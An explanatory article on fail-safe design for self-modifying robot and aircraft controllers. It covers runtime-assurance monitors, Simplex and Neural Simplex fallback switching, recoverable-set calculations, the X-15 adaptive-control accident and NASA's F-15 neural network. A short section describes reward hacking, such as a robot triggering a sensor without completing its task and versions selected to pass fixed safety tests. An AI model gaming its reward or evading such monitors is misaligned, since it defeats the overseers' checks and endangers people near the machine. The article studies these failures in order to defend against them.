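# Fail-safe design for robots and vehicles whose control policies change themselves

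## What can go wrong when a controller changes itself, and where it can be stopped

Fail-safe design means arranging a machine so that it ends up in a harmless condition when something in it goes wrong. Railway engineers built signals that show stop if the wire breaks, and lift makers fitted brakes that grip the rails if the rope snaps. These designers knew how the machine behaves when it works properly. Engineers can't be as certain about some robots, aircraft and cars, because a learning system produced the rule that controls them, and that rule keeps changing after they enter service. Safety engineers then have to plan for a fault in which every part works but the new rule is bad.

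All these machines run a feedback loop. Sensors measure position, speed and surroundings. A rule called the *policy*, often a neural network or a program, turns these measurements into a command. Motors, brakes or control surfaces carry out the command, the machine moves, and the sensors measure again, usually many times a second. Since each command alters the next measurement, errors can grow with each cycle. For example, a steering correction that is slightly too strong leaves a larger error on the other side, which leads to an even stronger correction.

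A *policy generator* is whatever produces or changes the policy: an adaptation law, a training process, or a language model that writes code. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) use "generator" slightly differently, for anything that proposes actions to a separate safety check, whether a learned policy, a language-model planner or an optimiser. But their concern is the same, because they want a safety argument that still holds when the generator is replaced.

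### Three speeds of change

The fastest change happens within a run. In adaptive control, an adaptation law adjusts numbers inside the controller while the machine moves, to make up for changes such as a heavier load or a damaged part. Each version of the policy may last only half a second, which is too short for anyone to inspect it. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, point out that traditional methods need a known model structure, and that even newer methods that need no model have no memory, so the controller must usually adapt again when old conditions return.

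Retraining is slower and takes place between runs. Engineers collect data from operation, train on it, and install the result. Until the next update, the machine runs a *frozen model*, a learned model whose parameters do not change in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its approach on this difference. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in 2024, separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which changes as it operates. Each new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance, which limits how often a designer can update it. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a learning system, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself, and the agency regards that as a research topic.

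A language model can also write a new program for the machine, which may take seconds or days. This differs from other kinds of self-change in how much can change at once. Two programs written for the same request may share no structure, so the old program's good record is weak evidence about how the new one will behave. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model translating a program can return a valid, plausible-looking one that behaves subtly differently from the original.

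### Why the argument for one version may not hold for the next

Test results, proofs and hours of incident-free operation apply to a particular policy. When that policy changes, they can stop applying in at least three ways.

A controller that keeps learning can forget safe behaviour. Coursey and colleagues studied this in simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. One robot, a running "half-cheetah", had to stay under about 3.2 m/s while it lost and regained a leg every million time steps. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method that builds a safety limit into each update, broke the speed limit on about 500 time steps per task, compared with about 7,400 for an ordinary method without one. But CPO also forgot the most. On returning to an earlier condition, it had lost 0.59 of its learned gain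 in reward, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary method. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), an earlier paper from the group, also found that CPO forgets more than a method designed for continual learning.

Those forgetting scores measure lost skill at running, not whether the policy still kept to the speed limit. More direct evidence comes from a simulated arm that had to do household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. When the task changed from a faucet to a button, CPO's violations jumped, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. That jump alone could reflect inexperience with the new task. But violations jumped again when the arm returned to the button task later in the sequence, which is harder to explain unless training on other tasks had overwritten what it had learned. A modified method that penalised violations in the reward and protected older parameters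 avoided the jumps, but it completed 14% of tasks on average, compared with 85% for CPO. Coursey and colleagues ran five random seeds per method, aimed to keep average violations low rather than prevent every violation, and told the algorithms when the task had changed, which a robot in service would often not be told.

Safety arguments also lapse because a new policy leads to states that nobody tested. Suppose a delivery robot's old policy took corners at walking pace and the new one takes them at running pace. The robot is still within its *operating domain* (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated system is allowed to run), but the old test results do not cover the new forces on its wheels or the new time it has to react to a pedestrian. Learning from recorded data carries a related danger, which is that a policy can look best where there is the least evidence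 for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that pick actions the data do not support, only because the learned estimate of those actions' value extrapolates badly.

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is the discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping kinds. Sometimes the scoring rule is wrong, and behaviour that is valid under the rule defeats its purpose, as when a robot learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. Designers then have to rewrite the reward. Sometimes the rule is reasonable but the training environment has a flaw, such as a simulator bug that permits motions no real machine could make, and designers have to fix the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging the real measure of success separately from the training reward, since the reward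 alone cannot reveal a gap between them. Safety tests can develop the same problem. If engineers keep generating new versions and select whichever one passes a fixed set of trials, the trials in effect become part of the reward, and a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety than it was the first time.

### Safe states, and machines that cannot simply stop

When a machine's policy goes bad, the right response depends on whether the machine can reach a *safe state*. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For the machines considered here, that means a condition they can stay in without causing harm, such as standing still off the road. A *fail-safe* machine gives up its task and goes to such a state.

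A *fail-operational* machine keeps working after a failure, but sources differ on how well it must work. Stolte and colleagues reserve the term for systems that keep their full nominal performance, and call a system that continues with less "fail-degraded", as a car engine does in limp-home mode. They also report an older usage, from the real-time systems specialist Kopetz, that requires only a minimal level of service. Kopetz's sense suits a machine with a deliberately simple backup, because such a machine keeps working at reduced ability.

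Either label applies to a particular fault at a particular level of the system. In a steering system with two electric motors, one motor may respond to a fault by producing no torque. That motor has failed safe, but whether the car can still steer depends on the torque of the other motor. The automotive definitions also assume a complete specification and cover faults in the equipment, whereas a bad policy can run on equipment that works perfectly. The terms still apply to controllers that change themselves, but the methods used to detect equipment faults may not detect a bad policy.

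For a wheeled robot, fail-safe is often sufficient, because it can brake and stand. An aeroplane in flight has no such option. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, observe that ground vehicles and vertical-take-off aircraft can bring themselves to rest in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aircraft may instead need a safe circle in which to loiter. Flying the circle takes working sensors, engines and control surfaces, and it lasts only as long as the fuel, so whatever takes over must be able to fly. Highly automated cars fall in between. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that when no driver is supervising, the car has to keep steering and braking after a failure for long enough to reach a safe state, which calls for redundant equipment. (Standards writers call the condition in which an automated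 car ends an abandoned trip its minimal risk condition.)

### Three places to stop a bad policy

Designers can intervene before the change, between the change and its use, or during operation.

*Bounded adaptation* is learning that may change the policy only within limits fixed beforehand. For example, an adaptation law might be allowed to change a gain by at most a tenth. The limit works however fast the policy changes, and it is the only one of the three protections that acts on the learning itself. Its weakness is that limiting a policy's parameters may not limit its behaviour. Coursey and colleagues tried a soft version, elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the training loss for each parameter. Here θᵢ* is the parameter's old value, Fᵢ estimates how much it mattered for the earlier task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One variant gave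 the most protection to parameters associated with low-violation behaviour. The half-cheetah still broke its speed limit on about 6,300 time steps per task, not far below the figure for the unprotected method.

An *admission test* is a check that a new policy must pass before it replaces the one in use. It may be a mathematical proof, a batch of simulations or a set of supervised trials. It suits retraining and newly written programs, where there is time for testing, but it can do little about a policy that changes several times a second. Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers may not need to verify the whole machine again if an updated component demonstrably meets the same obligations towards the rest of the system as the old one did. This depends on someone having written down all of those obligations.

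*Runtime assurance* is a safeguard for an unverified policy while it operates. A *monitor* switches control between the learned policy and a *fallback controller*, a simpler controller that takes over when the learned policy cannot be trusted. The fallback is usually rule-based and separately verified. Simplex, the best-known form, switches to the fallback when the machine nears the limit of what the fallback can handle. Some designs use an *action check*, either alongside this switching or in place of it. The check tests each proposed action before the machine carries it out, and an action that fails may be altered or refused without a full handover.

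The untrusted controller in such an arrangement can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked without any information about why the pilot had stopped flying. This approach is also attractive for learned policies, because engineers who have verified the safety mechanism do not have to repeat the work when the main controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless present runtime assurance as an addition to confidence in the main controller, not a replacement for it. The safety mechanism also works only if the learned policy cannot bypass it to command the motors.

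### How far a robot needs to stop

A monitor must act while the fallback controller can still save the machine. The states from which the controller can do this form the *recoverable set*. For a robot driving toward a wall, school-level physics is enough to calculate this set.

Suppose a robot moves at v = 2 m/s and its fallback controller only brakes, at b = 4 m/s². The brakes engage τ = 0.1 s after the monitor should react, and the robot covers vτ = 0.2 m during that delay. It then travels v²/(2b) = 4/8 = 0.5 m while braking to a stop, the same expression that appears in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016). Its total stopping distance is 0.7 m.

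The same sum works for any speed. If d is the distance to the wall, a robot moving towards it is recoverable when

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b).

A robot that is standing still or backing away is recoverable at any distance. Turned round, the condition gives the highest speed from which the robot can still stop in the distance d:

v_max = √(b²τ² + 2bd) − bτ.

At 0.7 m this gives 2 m/s, as expected. In the region beyond the curve, the robot has not touched anything yet, but a collision is already certain. Hobbs and colleagues, who derive the set without including a delay, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. A monitor that waits for contact, or for some small fixed clearance, will switch too late at high speed.

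Longer delays and slippery floors both shrink the set:

| Delay | Braking | Distance needed from 2 m/s | Highest recoverable speed at 0.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4 m/s² | 0.7 m | 2.00 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 1.1 m | 1.45 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 2 m/s² (slippery floor) | 1.2 m | 1.49 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 2 m/s² (slippery floor) | 1.6 m | 1.18 m/s |

If the monitor still uses the figures for a dry floor and hands over at 0.7 m, the robot hits the wall even though the fallback controller works correctly. On the slippery floor it hits at about 1.4 m/s. On a dry floor with a delay of 0.3 s, it hits at about 1.8 m/s because it has only 0.1 m left to brake.

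The calculation also assumes that the robot holds its speed during the delay, which underestimates the stopping distance if the learned policy is accelerating the robot. If it accelerates at 4 m/s² for that tenth of a second, the robot covers 0.22 m, reaches 2.4 m/s, and needs another 0.72 m to brake, for a total of 0.94 m. Obstacles moving towards the robot increase the gap needed. A person who walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 0.9 m in the 0.6 s that the robot takes to stop from a steady 2 m/s, so the gap at the start has to be at least 1.6 m.

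Few machines are simple enough for a formula like this one. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the machine repeatedly simulates the fallback manoeuvre from its present state during operation, and switches to it before the simulated path would no longer end somewhere safe. The simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs, so a machine that takes a long time to recover needs wider margins.

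The learned policy affects the formula for the wall only through the speed and acceleration it can produce. Retraining the network or writing a new program therefore does not change the recoverable set, as long as the formula already uses the worst-case acceleration. Worn brakes, a heavier load or a slower computer do change it. A policy update can cause the same delay as a slower computer if the new network takes longer to run on the processor it shares with the monitor.

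## Aircraft that adjusted their own controls: the X-15 and NASA's neural-network F-15

Adaptive control is the fastest of the three kinds of self-change, and aircraft designers were flying it by the late 1950s. A control surface works by pushing against air, so the same small movement of the tail may barely turn an aircraft at the edge of space but turn it violently lower down. A controller therefore needs a different *gain* at each height and speed. The gain is the number of degrees the surface moves for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation. Designers wanted a "self-adaptive" controller that would find the right gain without measuring airspeed or pressure.

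The US Air Force tried adaptive control on F-94 and F-101 fighters, then chose a harder test, the X-15 rocket plane. A B-52 bomber dropped the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and it climbed as high as 354,200 feet. The air there is too thin for control surfaces to work, so small rockets called reaction controls have to turn the aircraft. The third of the three X-15s carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, on 65 flights starting in December 1961.

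### How the MH-96 set its gains

When the pilot moved the stick, a simple model inside the MH-96 calculated how the aircraft should respond. The calculated rotation built up smoothly, with a time constant of half a second in pitch (nose up and down) and a third of a second in roll. The controller subtracted the measured rotation from the model's and multiplied the difference by the gain. With a high enough gain, the aircraft follows the model closely regardless of its own aerodynamics, so the designers wanted the highest gain the aircraft could tolerate.

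Too much gain makes a feedback loop oscillate, and the MH-96 used that oscillation to set its gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller raised its gain until the loop began a small, self-sustaining oscillation, known as a *limit cycle*, then lowered the gain if the oscillation grew beyond a preset size. The MH-96 was meant to keep its gain near the *critical gain*, the gain at which the oscillation starts.

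The gain has to change as surface effectiveness changes. As a made-up example, suppose the loop oscillates when gain times surface effectiveness exceeds 10. In thin air, where the effectiveness is 5, the gain can be as high as 2. Lower down, where the effectiveness is 20, the gain must fall to 0.5. If it stays at 2, the product is 40, four times the limit.

In a simulator, the MH-96 gave acceptable handling even with aerodynamics so poor that pilots could not fly the aircraft unaided. In the other two X-15s, the pilot selected the gains, and pilots rated the two arrangements about the same in most phases of flight. The MH-96 did better where the air was thin, particularly on re-entry, because its higher gain damped out oscillations before the air forces built up.

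But the gain was away from its critical value most of the time, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Electrical noise, turbulence and busy stick movements added to the signal that the controller measured, so it lowered the gain when it should not have. Slack in the mechanical linkages absorbed small movements, so no oscillation appeared and the gain rose slowly past the critical value until a larger disturbance took up the slack and shook the aircraft. Pilots rarely noticed either error, as Thompson and Welsh also found in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*.

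Large commands caused the most dangerous error. The surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second, so a 20-degree swing took about 0.8 s. When the controller commanded faster swings, the surfaces lagged behind, and a late correction can push an aircraft further the way it is already going. Large, slow signals also saturated the electronics and hid the small, fast oscillation that the gain changer used, so it raised the gain when it should have lowered it. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in pitch could leave no surface movement to control roll. This made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

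### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on a high-altitude flight with a full list of experiments. The aircraft broke up 4 minutes 47 seconds after launch. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the times of events to the second.

One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe on the wingtip began arcing, causing an electrical disturbance that lasted nearly three minutes. Twenty-one seconds into the disturbance, Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments that supplied his flight data. He then switched his main attitude indicator into a mode that pilots used only occasionally. While rocking the wings for an experiment, he banked further than planned, and the nose started to drift slowly to the right. At 2 minutes 21 seconds he reported that he had lost the pitch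 and roll dampers, which resist unwanted rotation. The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* records that the dampers tripped out and were then reset.

The aircraft peaked at 2 minutes 44 seconds, at about 261,000 feet according to ground control and 266,000 according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*. Adams was trying to hold a precise attitude. At 2 minutes 58 seconds he switched to the left-hand stick, which operated the reaction rockets directly, but left the MH-96 engaged. He did not correct the drift, and his inputs suited the indicator's usual mode better than the one he had selected. Ground control kept telling him he was in good shape. He said the aircraft felt "squirrelly", and at 3 minutes 54 seconds he reported a spin.

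The X-15 came out of the spin after three turns, into an upside-down dive at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

### What investigators found, and what later analysts argue

The joint Air Force and NASA accident board attributed much of the accident to the pilot's situation. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* lists a heavy workload and vertigo among the board's findings. Barshi and colleagues consider it speculation that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation, and they found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres.

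In a new review published by NASA's Engineering and Safety Center in 2014, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call the crash the only one to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi and colleagues, two of whom worked on that review with Orr, trace the accident to a management decision not to require tests in flight-like conditions for experimental equipment that was not "flight critical". They also fault the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams to the trouble, and think he would very likely have survived if ground control had called off the mission at the first signs of it.

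The adaptive system may have played a part at two points in the accident, and the evidence is stronger for the dive. NASA's staff wrote in 1971 that saturation left the aircraft without damping or effective control after the spin, so its motions continued until they exceeded what the structure could bear. Barshi and colleagues also attribute the destruction to loads from the limit cycle. They add that the MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain, and that the oscillation would probably have been prevented if Adams had disengaged the system.

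The MH-96's part in causing the spin is less certain. Barshi and colleagues conclude that its design let a failure in the system interfere with the pilot's control. The gain logic may explain how. The MH-96 used its gain values to decide when to bring in the reaction rockets, because a high gain normally meant thin air. Electrical noise lowered the gain, so it could also weaken or interrupt the rockets at an altitude where the aircraft depended on them. NASA shows one recording in which an electrical disturbance degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched from the automatic rockets to the manual ones. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also treats the electrical, control and instrument failures as a chain that shaped Adams's decisions.

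Control theorists have concentrated on how the MH-96 adjusted its gain. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the controller, then designed a replacement with a mathematical proof of stability, which the MH-96 lacked. Their work is good evidence that a better adaptation law could have handled the dive, but much weaker evidence that it would have prevented the accident. The proof assumes that the model and sensors are right, and a stable controller would not have repaired the display or stopped the arcing.

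### Parameter drift, and two ways to stop it

Another problem for modern adaptation laws is *parameter drift*, in which a controller's parameters keep changing although nothing useful is left to learn. It can occur even in a machine with one gain.

Let x be an unwanted rotation that the controller should hold at zero, and suppose that

dx/dt = a·x + u.

Here u is the command and a is a positive number that the designer does not know. Without control, x grows. The controller uses u = −k·y, where y is the measured rotation, and x dies away if k is larger than a. Since a is unknown, the controller raises k for as long as it measures an error:

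dk/dt = γ·y².

With a perfect sensor, this works. Once k is large enough, x shrinks towards zero, y² shrinks with it, and k levels off.

If sensor noise flips rapidly between +0.1 and −0.1, y² is about 0.01 even when the machine is almost perfectly still. With γ = 10, the gain rises by 0.1 every second, and it never comes back down because a square is never negative. If k starts at 5, which is plenty for a = 1, it reaches 50 after seven and a half minutes. If delays in the sensor and motors make the loop unstable above 50, the machine seems to work perfectly until then and starts to shake once k passes that limit.

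A *dead zone* stops adaptation when the measured error is small. If the controller adapts only when y is larger than 0.15 in either direction, noise of 0.1 can't raise the gain, and k stays at 5. However, a small error can remain indefinitely. For example, a steady push of 0.16 holds x at 0.16/(5 − 1) = 0.04. Even with the noise, the measurement never exceeds 0.14, so the gain never rises to reduce the error.

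*Projection* clips the parameter to a fixed range. If the range ends at 20, noise raises the gain from 5 to 20 in two and a half minutes, and then the gain stops rising. The machine remains stable, but it multiplies the noise by 20 instead of 5, which increases jitter and wear. The limit also prevents the controller from compensating for some damage. If damage raises a to 25, the machine needs a gain above 25, which the controller can't supply. For a neural network, projection means clipping many weights to a region that somebody has certified beforehand.

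The dead zone depends on a correct estimate of the noise. If vibration doubles the noise to 0.2, the measured error is always outside the dead zone, and the gain rises by 0.4 a second as if the dead zone were not there:

| Protection | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unstable after 7.5 minutes | Unstable after 1.9 minutes |
| Dead zone of 0.15 | Gain stays at 5 | Unstable after 1.9 minutes |
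| Projection, maximum 20 | Gain stops at 20 after 2.5 minutes | Gain stops at 20 after 38 seconds |
| Both | Gain stays at 5 | Gain stops at 20 after 38 seconds |

Using both makes sense, because the dead zone prevents needless change in normal conditions and projection still holds when the noise estimate is wrong.

### The neural network on NASA's F-15

NASA used both protections when its Intelligent Flight Control System project flew a learning neural network on a heavily modified F-15. Williams, in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, says the project aimed to improve performance in normal flight and keep the aircraft stable after failures, including unforeseen damage. In 2006, the team let the network learn in real time while the aircraft flew with simulated failures, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network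 Based Flight Control System*.

The network supplemented a baseline controller that used dynamic inversion, a method that works backwards from the rotation the pilot wants to the control-surface movements that should produce it. This method needs a model of the aircraft, and damage makes the model wrong. The network added a correction for the difference between how the aircraft should have responded and how it did.

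For pitch, this network was small enough to write on one line. Slides by Bosworth, a NASA engineer, show seven inputs, among them the pitch error, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and a constant. The network multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results. Each weight W changed according to

dW/dt = −G·(E·B + L·|E|·W),

where E is the error, B is the input belonging to that weight, and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weight back towards zero. If the error keeps the same sign and the input stays constant, the two terms cancel when the size of W reaches |B|/L, so this "leak" already discourages endless growth. The designers added dead zones on the signals that drove learning, and fixed limits on the weights.

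The F-15's engineers also limited the network's output. The network ran on a single research computer, while the baseline control laws stayed in the aircraft's redundant flight computers. A "floating limiter" between the two kept the network's correction within a window that could shift only slowly. If the correction stayed at the edge of the window for too long, or reached an outer limit, the system switched the adaptation off and returned to conventional control.

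Suppose the window allows a change of 1 unit and shifts by 0.5 units a second, and the limiter disengages after the output has been at the window's edge for two seconds. (These are not NASA's settings.) If a fault makes the network's output jump from 0 to 5, the limiter passes 1 unit at once, raises the correction to 2 over the next two seconds, and then disengages. The aircraft never receives the other 3 units. But an output that climbs by 0.4 units a second stays inside the moving window, and nothing stops it before the outer limit. The limiter therefore works well against sudden faults but leaves slow drift to the dead zones and weight limits.

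Limiting a command can disrupt the learning. When a limit prevents the full correction, the error remains, and an ordinary adaptation law keeps changing the weights even though they are no longer the cause. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) reports flight simulations in which the aircraft became unstable when the designers limited the adaptive command without changing the adaptation law. They fixed this by changing the law to account for the part of the command that the limit had removed.

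### Where adaptation helped the F-15 and where it did not

NASA's engineers simulated two kinds of failure in flight. To imitate a jammed control surface, they froze one of the two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's control in pitch and roll. A pitch command then had only half its usual effect and also rolled the aircraft. The canards, small wings near the nose, normally moved in response to the angle of attack, which kept the aircraft stable in pitch. To imitate damage that makes an aircraft unstable, the engineers changed the signal that controlled this movement.

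Pilots flew in close formation and tracked another aircraft in a 3 g turn, with the adaptation on and off, and rated how hard each task was. The adaptation was meant to improve flying qualities by one full level when a failure was present.

With the frozen stabilator, adaptation generally improved the response in pitch. In roll, it introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft swinging. A plausible reason is that the pilot and the network were both correcting the same error while the network kept changing how the aircraft responded to the stick.

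With the destabilising failure, adaptation improved the stability margins, which measure how much extra gain or delay the control loop can take before it oscillates. The aircraft also followed the desired response more closely. However, the network's weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring, so a margin measured at one moment might no longer apply a minute later.

These real flights are stronger evidence than simulation. But the engineers chose the failures in advance and could remove them at will, and according to a NASA fact sheet, the tests were to take place within a limited range of speeds and altitudes. The flights don't show how the network would have performed after unforeseen damage, which was part of the reason for building it.

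### When a fixed limit is too wide

The MH-96 also kept its gain between a minimum and a maximum, which is in effect a form of projection. The maximum suited the thin air at the top of a flight. NASA found that the pitch gain was at this maximum during one of the earlier losses of roll control, far above the critical value for that part of the flight. A limit low enough to be safe throughout the flight would have removed the extra damping that made the MH-96 better than a fixed-gain system on re-entry.

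Designers can make the limit vary with speed and air pressure instead, but the aircraft then has to measure both. Self-adaptive control was attractive partly because it didn't need those measurements. On Adams's flight, the computer that supplied velocity and altitude showed a malfunction light from the second minute, and he had no reliable backup at high altitude.

The means of switching off the adaptation matter just as much. The MH-96 had monitors that detected failed electronic components, and they worked well enough that pilots often did not notice a failure. But in the final dive, the gain was wrong for the conditions, and the protection against that was a switch Adams had to remember while flying an aircraft out of control. The F-15's limiter was a clear improvement because it could disengage the network without the pilot. However, it responded to the size and speed of the network's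 correction, and even a small correction can be wrong when an aircraft is close to losing control. A monitor can detect that only if it compares the aircraft's state with the recoverable set.

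## Neural Simplex: a verified controller takes over while the learned one is retrained

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture makes that comparison. Sha, a computer scientist, and three colleagues presented it in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while a machine keeps running, and he described it again in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. An update from a training process raises the same difficulty as an engineer's upgrade, because the machine is already in service and nobody has much evidence about the new controller.

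Simplex has three parts: an untrusted controller (today often a learned policy), a fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers have to verify the fallback and the monitor, but they can treat the untrusted controller as a black box.

### When to hand over

The monitor checks the machine only at intervals, and between checks the machine keeps moving under the last command. If the monitor waits until the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable set, the next check may come too late. It therefore has to switch to the verified controller at the current check if the proposed command might take the machine out of that set before the next one.

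Let R be the recoverable set, s the current state and a the proposed command. Let F(s, a) be the set of states the machine could pass through before the next check, allowing for disturbances. The policy keeps control only if F(s, a) lies entirely inside R.

Suppose the machine is in R when the monitor checks a command. If the command passes, the machine will still be in R at the next check, and the monitor repeats the test. If the command fails, the fallback takes over at once and can keep the machine safe, by the definition of R. The argument is the same however the policy chose its command, so it still holds after retraining. It assumes that the machine starts in R and that R and F are correct.

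Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give figures for a simulated rover that make the rule easy to follow. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s, its fallback brakes at 1.6 m/s², and the monitor looks every 0.1 s. The rover must stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, with another 0.01 m for what its sensors may miss. At speed v it is recoverable if its distance d from the nearest obstacle satisfies

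d ≥ 0.21 + v²/3.2.

Suppose the rover is 0.40 m from an obstacle and drives straight at it at 0.6 m/s. It needs 0.32 m, so it is recoverable now. Whether the policy keeps control depends on what it proposes:

| Proposed command | Speed after 0.1 s | Distance left | Distance needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 1.6 m/s² | 0.44 m/s | 0.348 m | 0.271 m | Allow |
| Hold speed | 0.60 m/s | 0.340 m | 0.323 m | Allow |
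| Accelerate at 0.8 m/s² | 0.68 m/s | 0.336 m | 0.355 m | Hand over |
| Accelerate at 1.6 m/s² | 0.76 m/s | 0.332 m | 0.391 m | Hand over |

A monitor that tested only the present state would allow all four. After the hardest acceleration, it would hand over control one step late, and the rover would stop 0.15 m from the obstacle, inside the required 0.2 m clearance. If the monitor also ran only every 0.3 s, then even with perfectly working brakes the rover would reach top speed and hit the obstacle at about 0.3 m/s.

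Phan and colleagues list three ways to apply the rule. Engineers can shrink R in advance by the most the state could change in one step. This needs no prediction at run time, but it hands over control early. If the machine's behaviour is predictable enough, the monitor can instead simulate the proposed command for one step, as in the table. For a less predictable machine, the monitor can calculate the set of states that might follow. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, treat the choice of interval as a separate proof problem, which they call "decision sampling-time adequacy", and show how software can generate the proof.

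### Retraining during the handover

In the original Simplex, a policy that proposed an action leading to an unrecoverable state stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it by hand. That is reasonable if an engineer is going to fix the fault, but it ends the mission. Automatically returning control to the policy also makes little sense if it will repeat its mistake.

Neural Simplex adds a fourth part, an adaptation module, which retrains the policy while the fallback controls the machine. During that time the policy runs in "shadow mode". It still receives the machine's state and proposes a command at every step, but the command goes to the adaptation module instead of the motors. The module simulates the command for one step, scores the result, and adds it to a pool of training samples. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the pool to update the policy.

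For the rover, a proposal that would have triggered a handover scores −20,000, and reaching the target scores +10,000. Any other step loses 1 point plus 20 for each metre left to the target, so getting there sooner scores higher. The unsafe proposals are the most useful samples, and the rover collects them without carrying them out. The policy's parameters change only while the fallback is driving, which avoids the F-15's problem of a controller that changes while the pilot is using it.

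In many safe-learning methods, a filter replaces each unsafe action with a safe one, and the policy is trained on the replacement. Phan and colleagues compared this with their own method, which penalizes the policy for unsafe actions. They used each method to train policies for a million steps on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must balance upright, and then started the policies from the same 1,000 random positions. Every run of the policies trained on replacements ended in an unrecoverable action, after about 15 steps on average, while the policies trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The result was the same with two learning algorithms. The policies trained on replacements probably failed because they were never trained on their own unsafe actions and so didn't learn to avoid them.

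The policy gets control back when the machine is well clear of the boundary. For the rover, that means 0.81 m of free space, which is the 0.41 m it needs at top speed plus the distance it could cover in five steps. The monitor must then check at least four more times before another handover is possible, so that control does not switch rapidly between the two controllers. For a simulated artificial pancreas, the monitor instead simulates the policy for ten steps and returns control if no step would trigger a handover. A badly chosen return rule wastes time but does not endanger the machine, because the monitor keeps testing every command.

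### What retraining achieved

Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points through a field of 12 round obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of the runs, for a total of 70,974 steps, and each step produced one update. They then tested the policy without the safety system from 1,000 new starting points, both before and after the updates. The number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970, and the number in which the policy proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates came from places where the rover got into trouble.

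After 20,000 updates, the policy had fewer unsafe runs than at the start but a slightly worse average score. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the policy was learning only one course.

The artificial pancreas delivers insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can only switch the pump off and cannot remove insulin already delivered, so the monitor has to act well before blood sugar falls below the safe range. The designers deliberately undertrained the first policy. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested alone, the original policy reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 trials, and the retrained policy did so in none.

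These are large improvements, but they come from simulations in which the monitor's model of the machine was correct. The rover still had eight failures after retraining, so the fallback has to stay in place.

### Storing a checked escape plan

A fallback controller is hard to verify when the machine has complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not need this verification. A monitor stores a list of backup commands that it has already checked, and the machine carries out a new command only after the monitor has checked a new list of backup commands to follow it.

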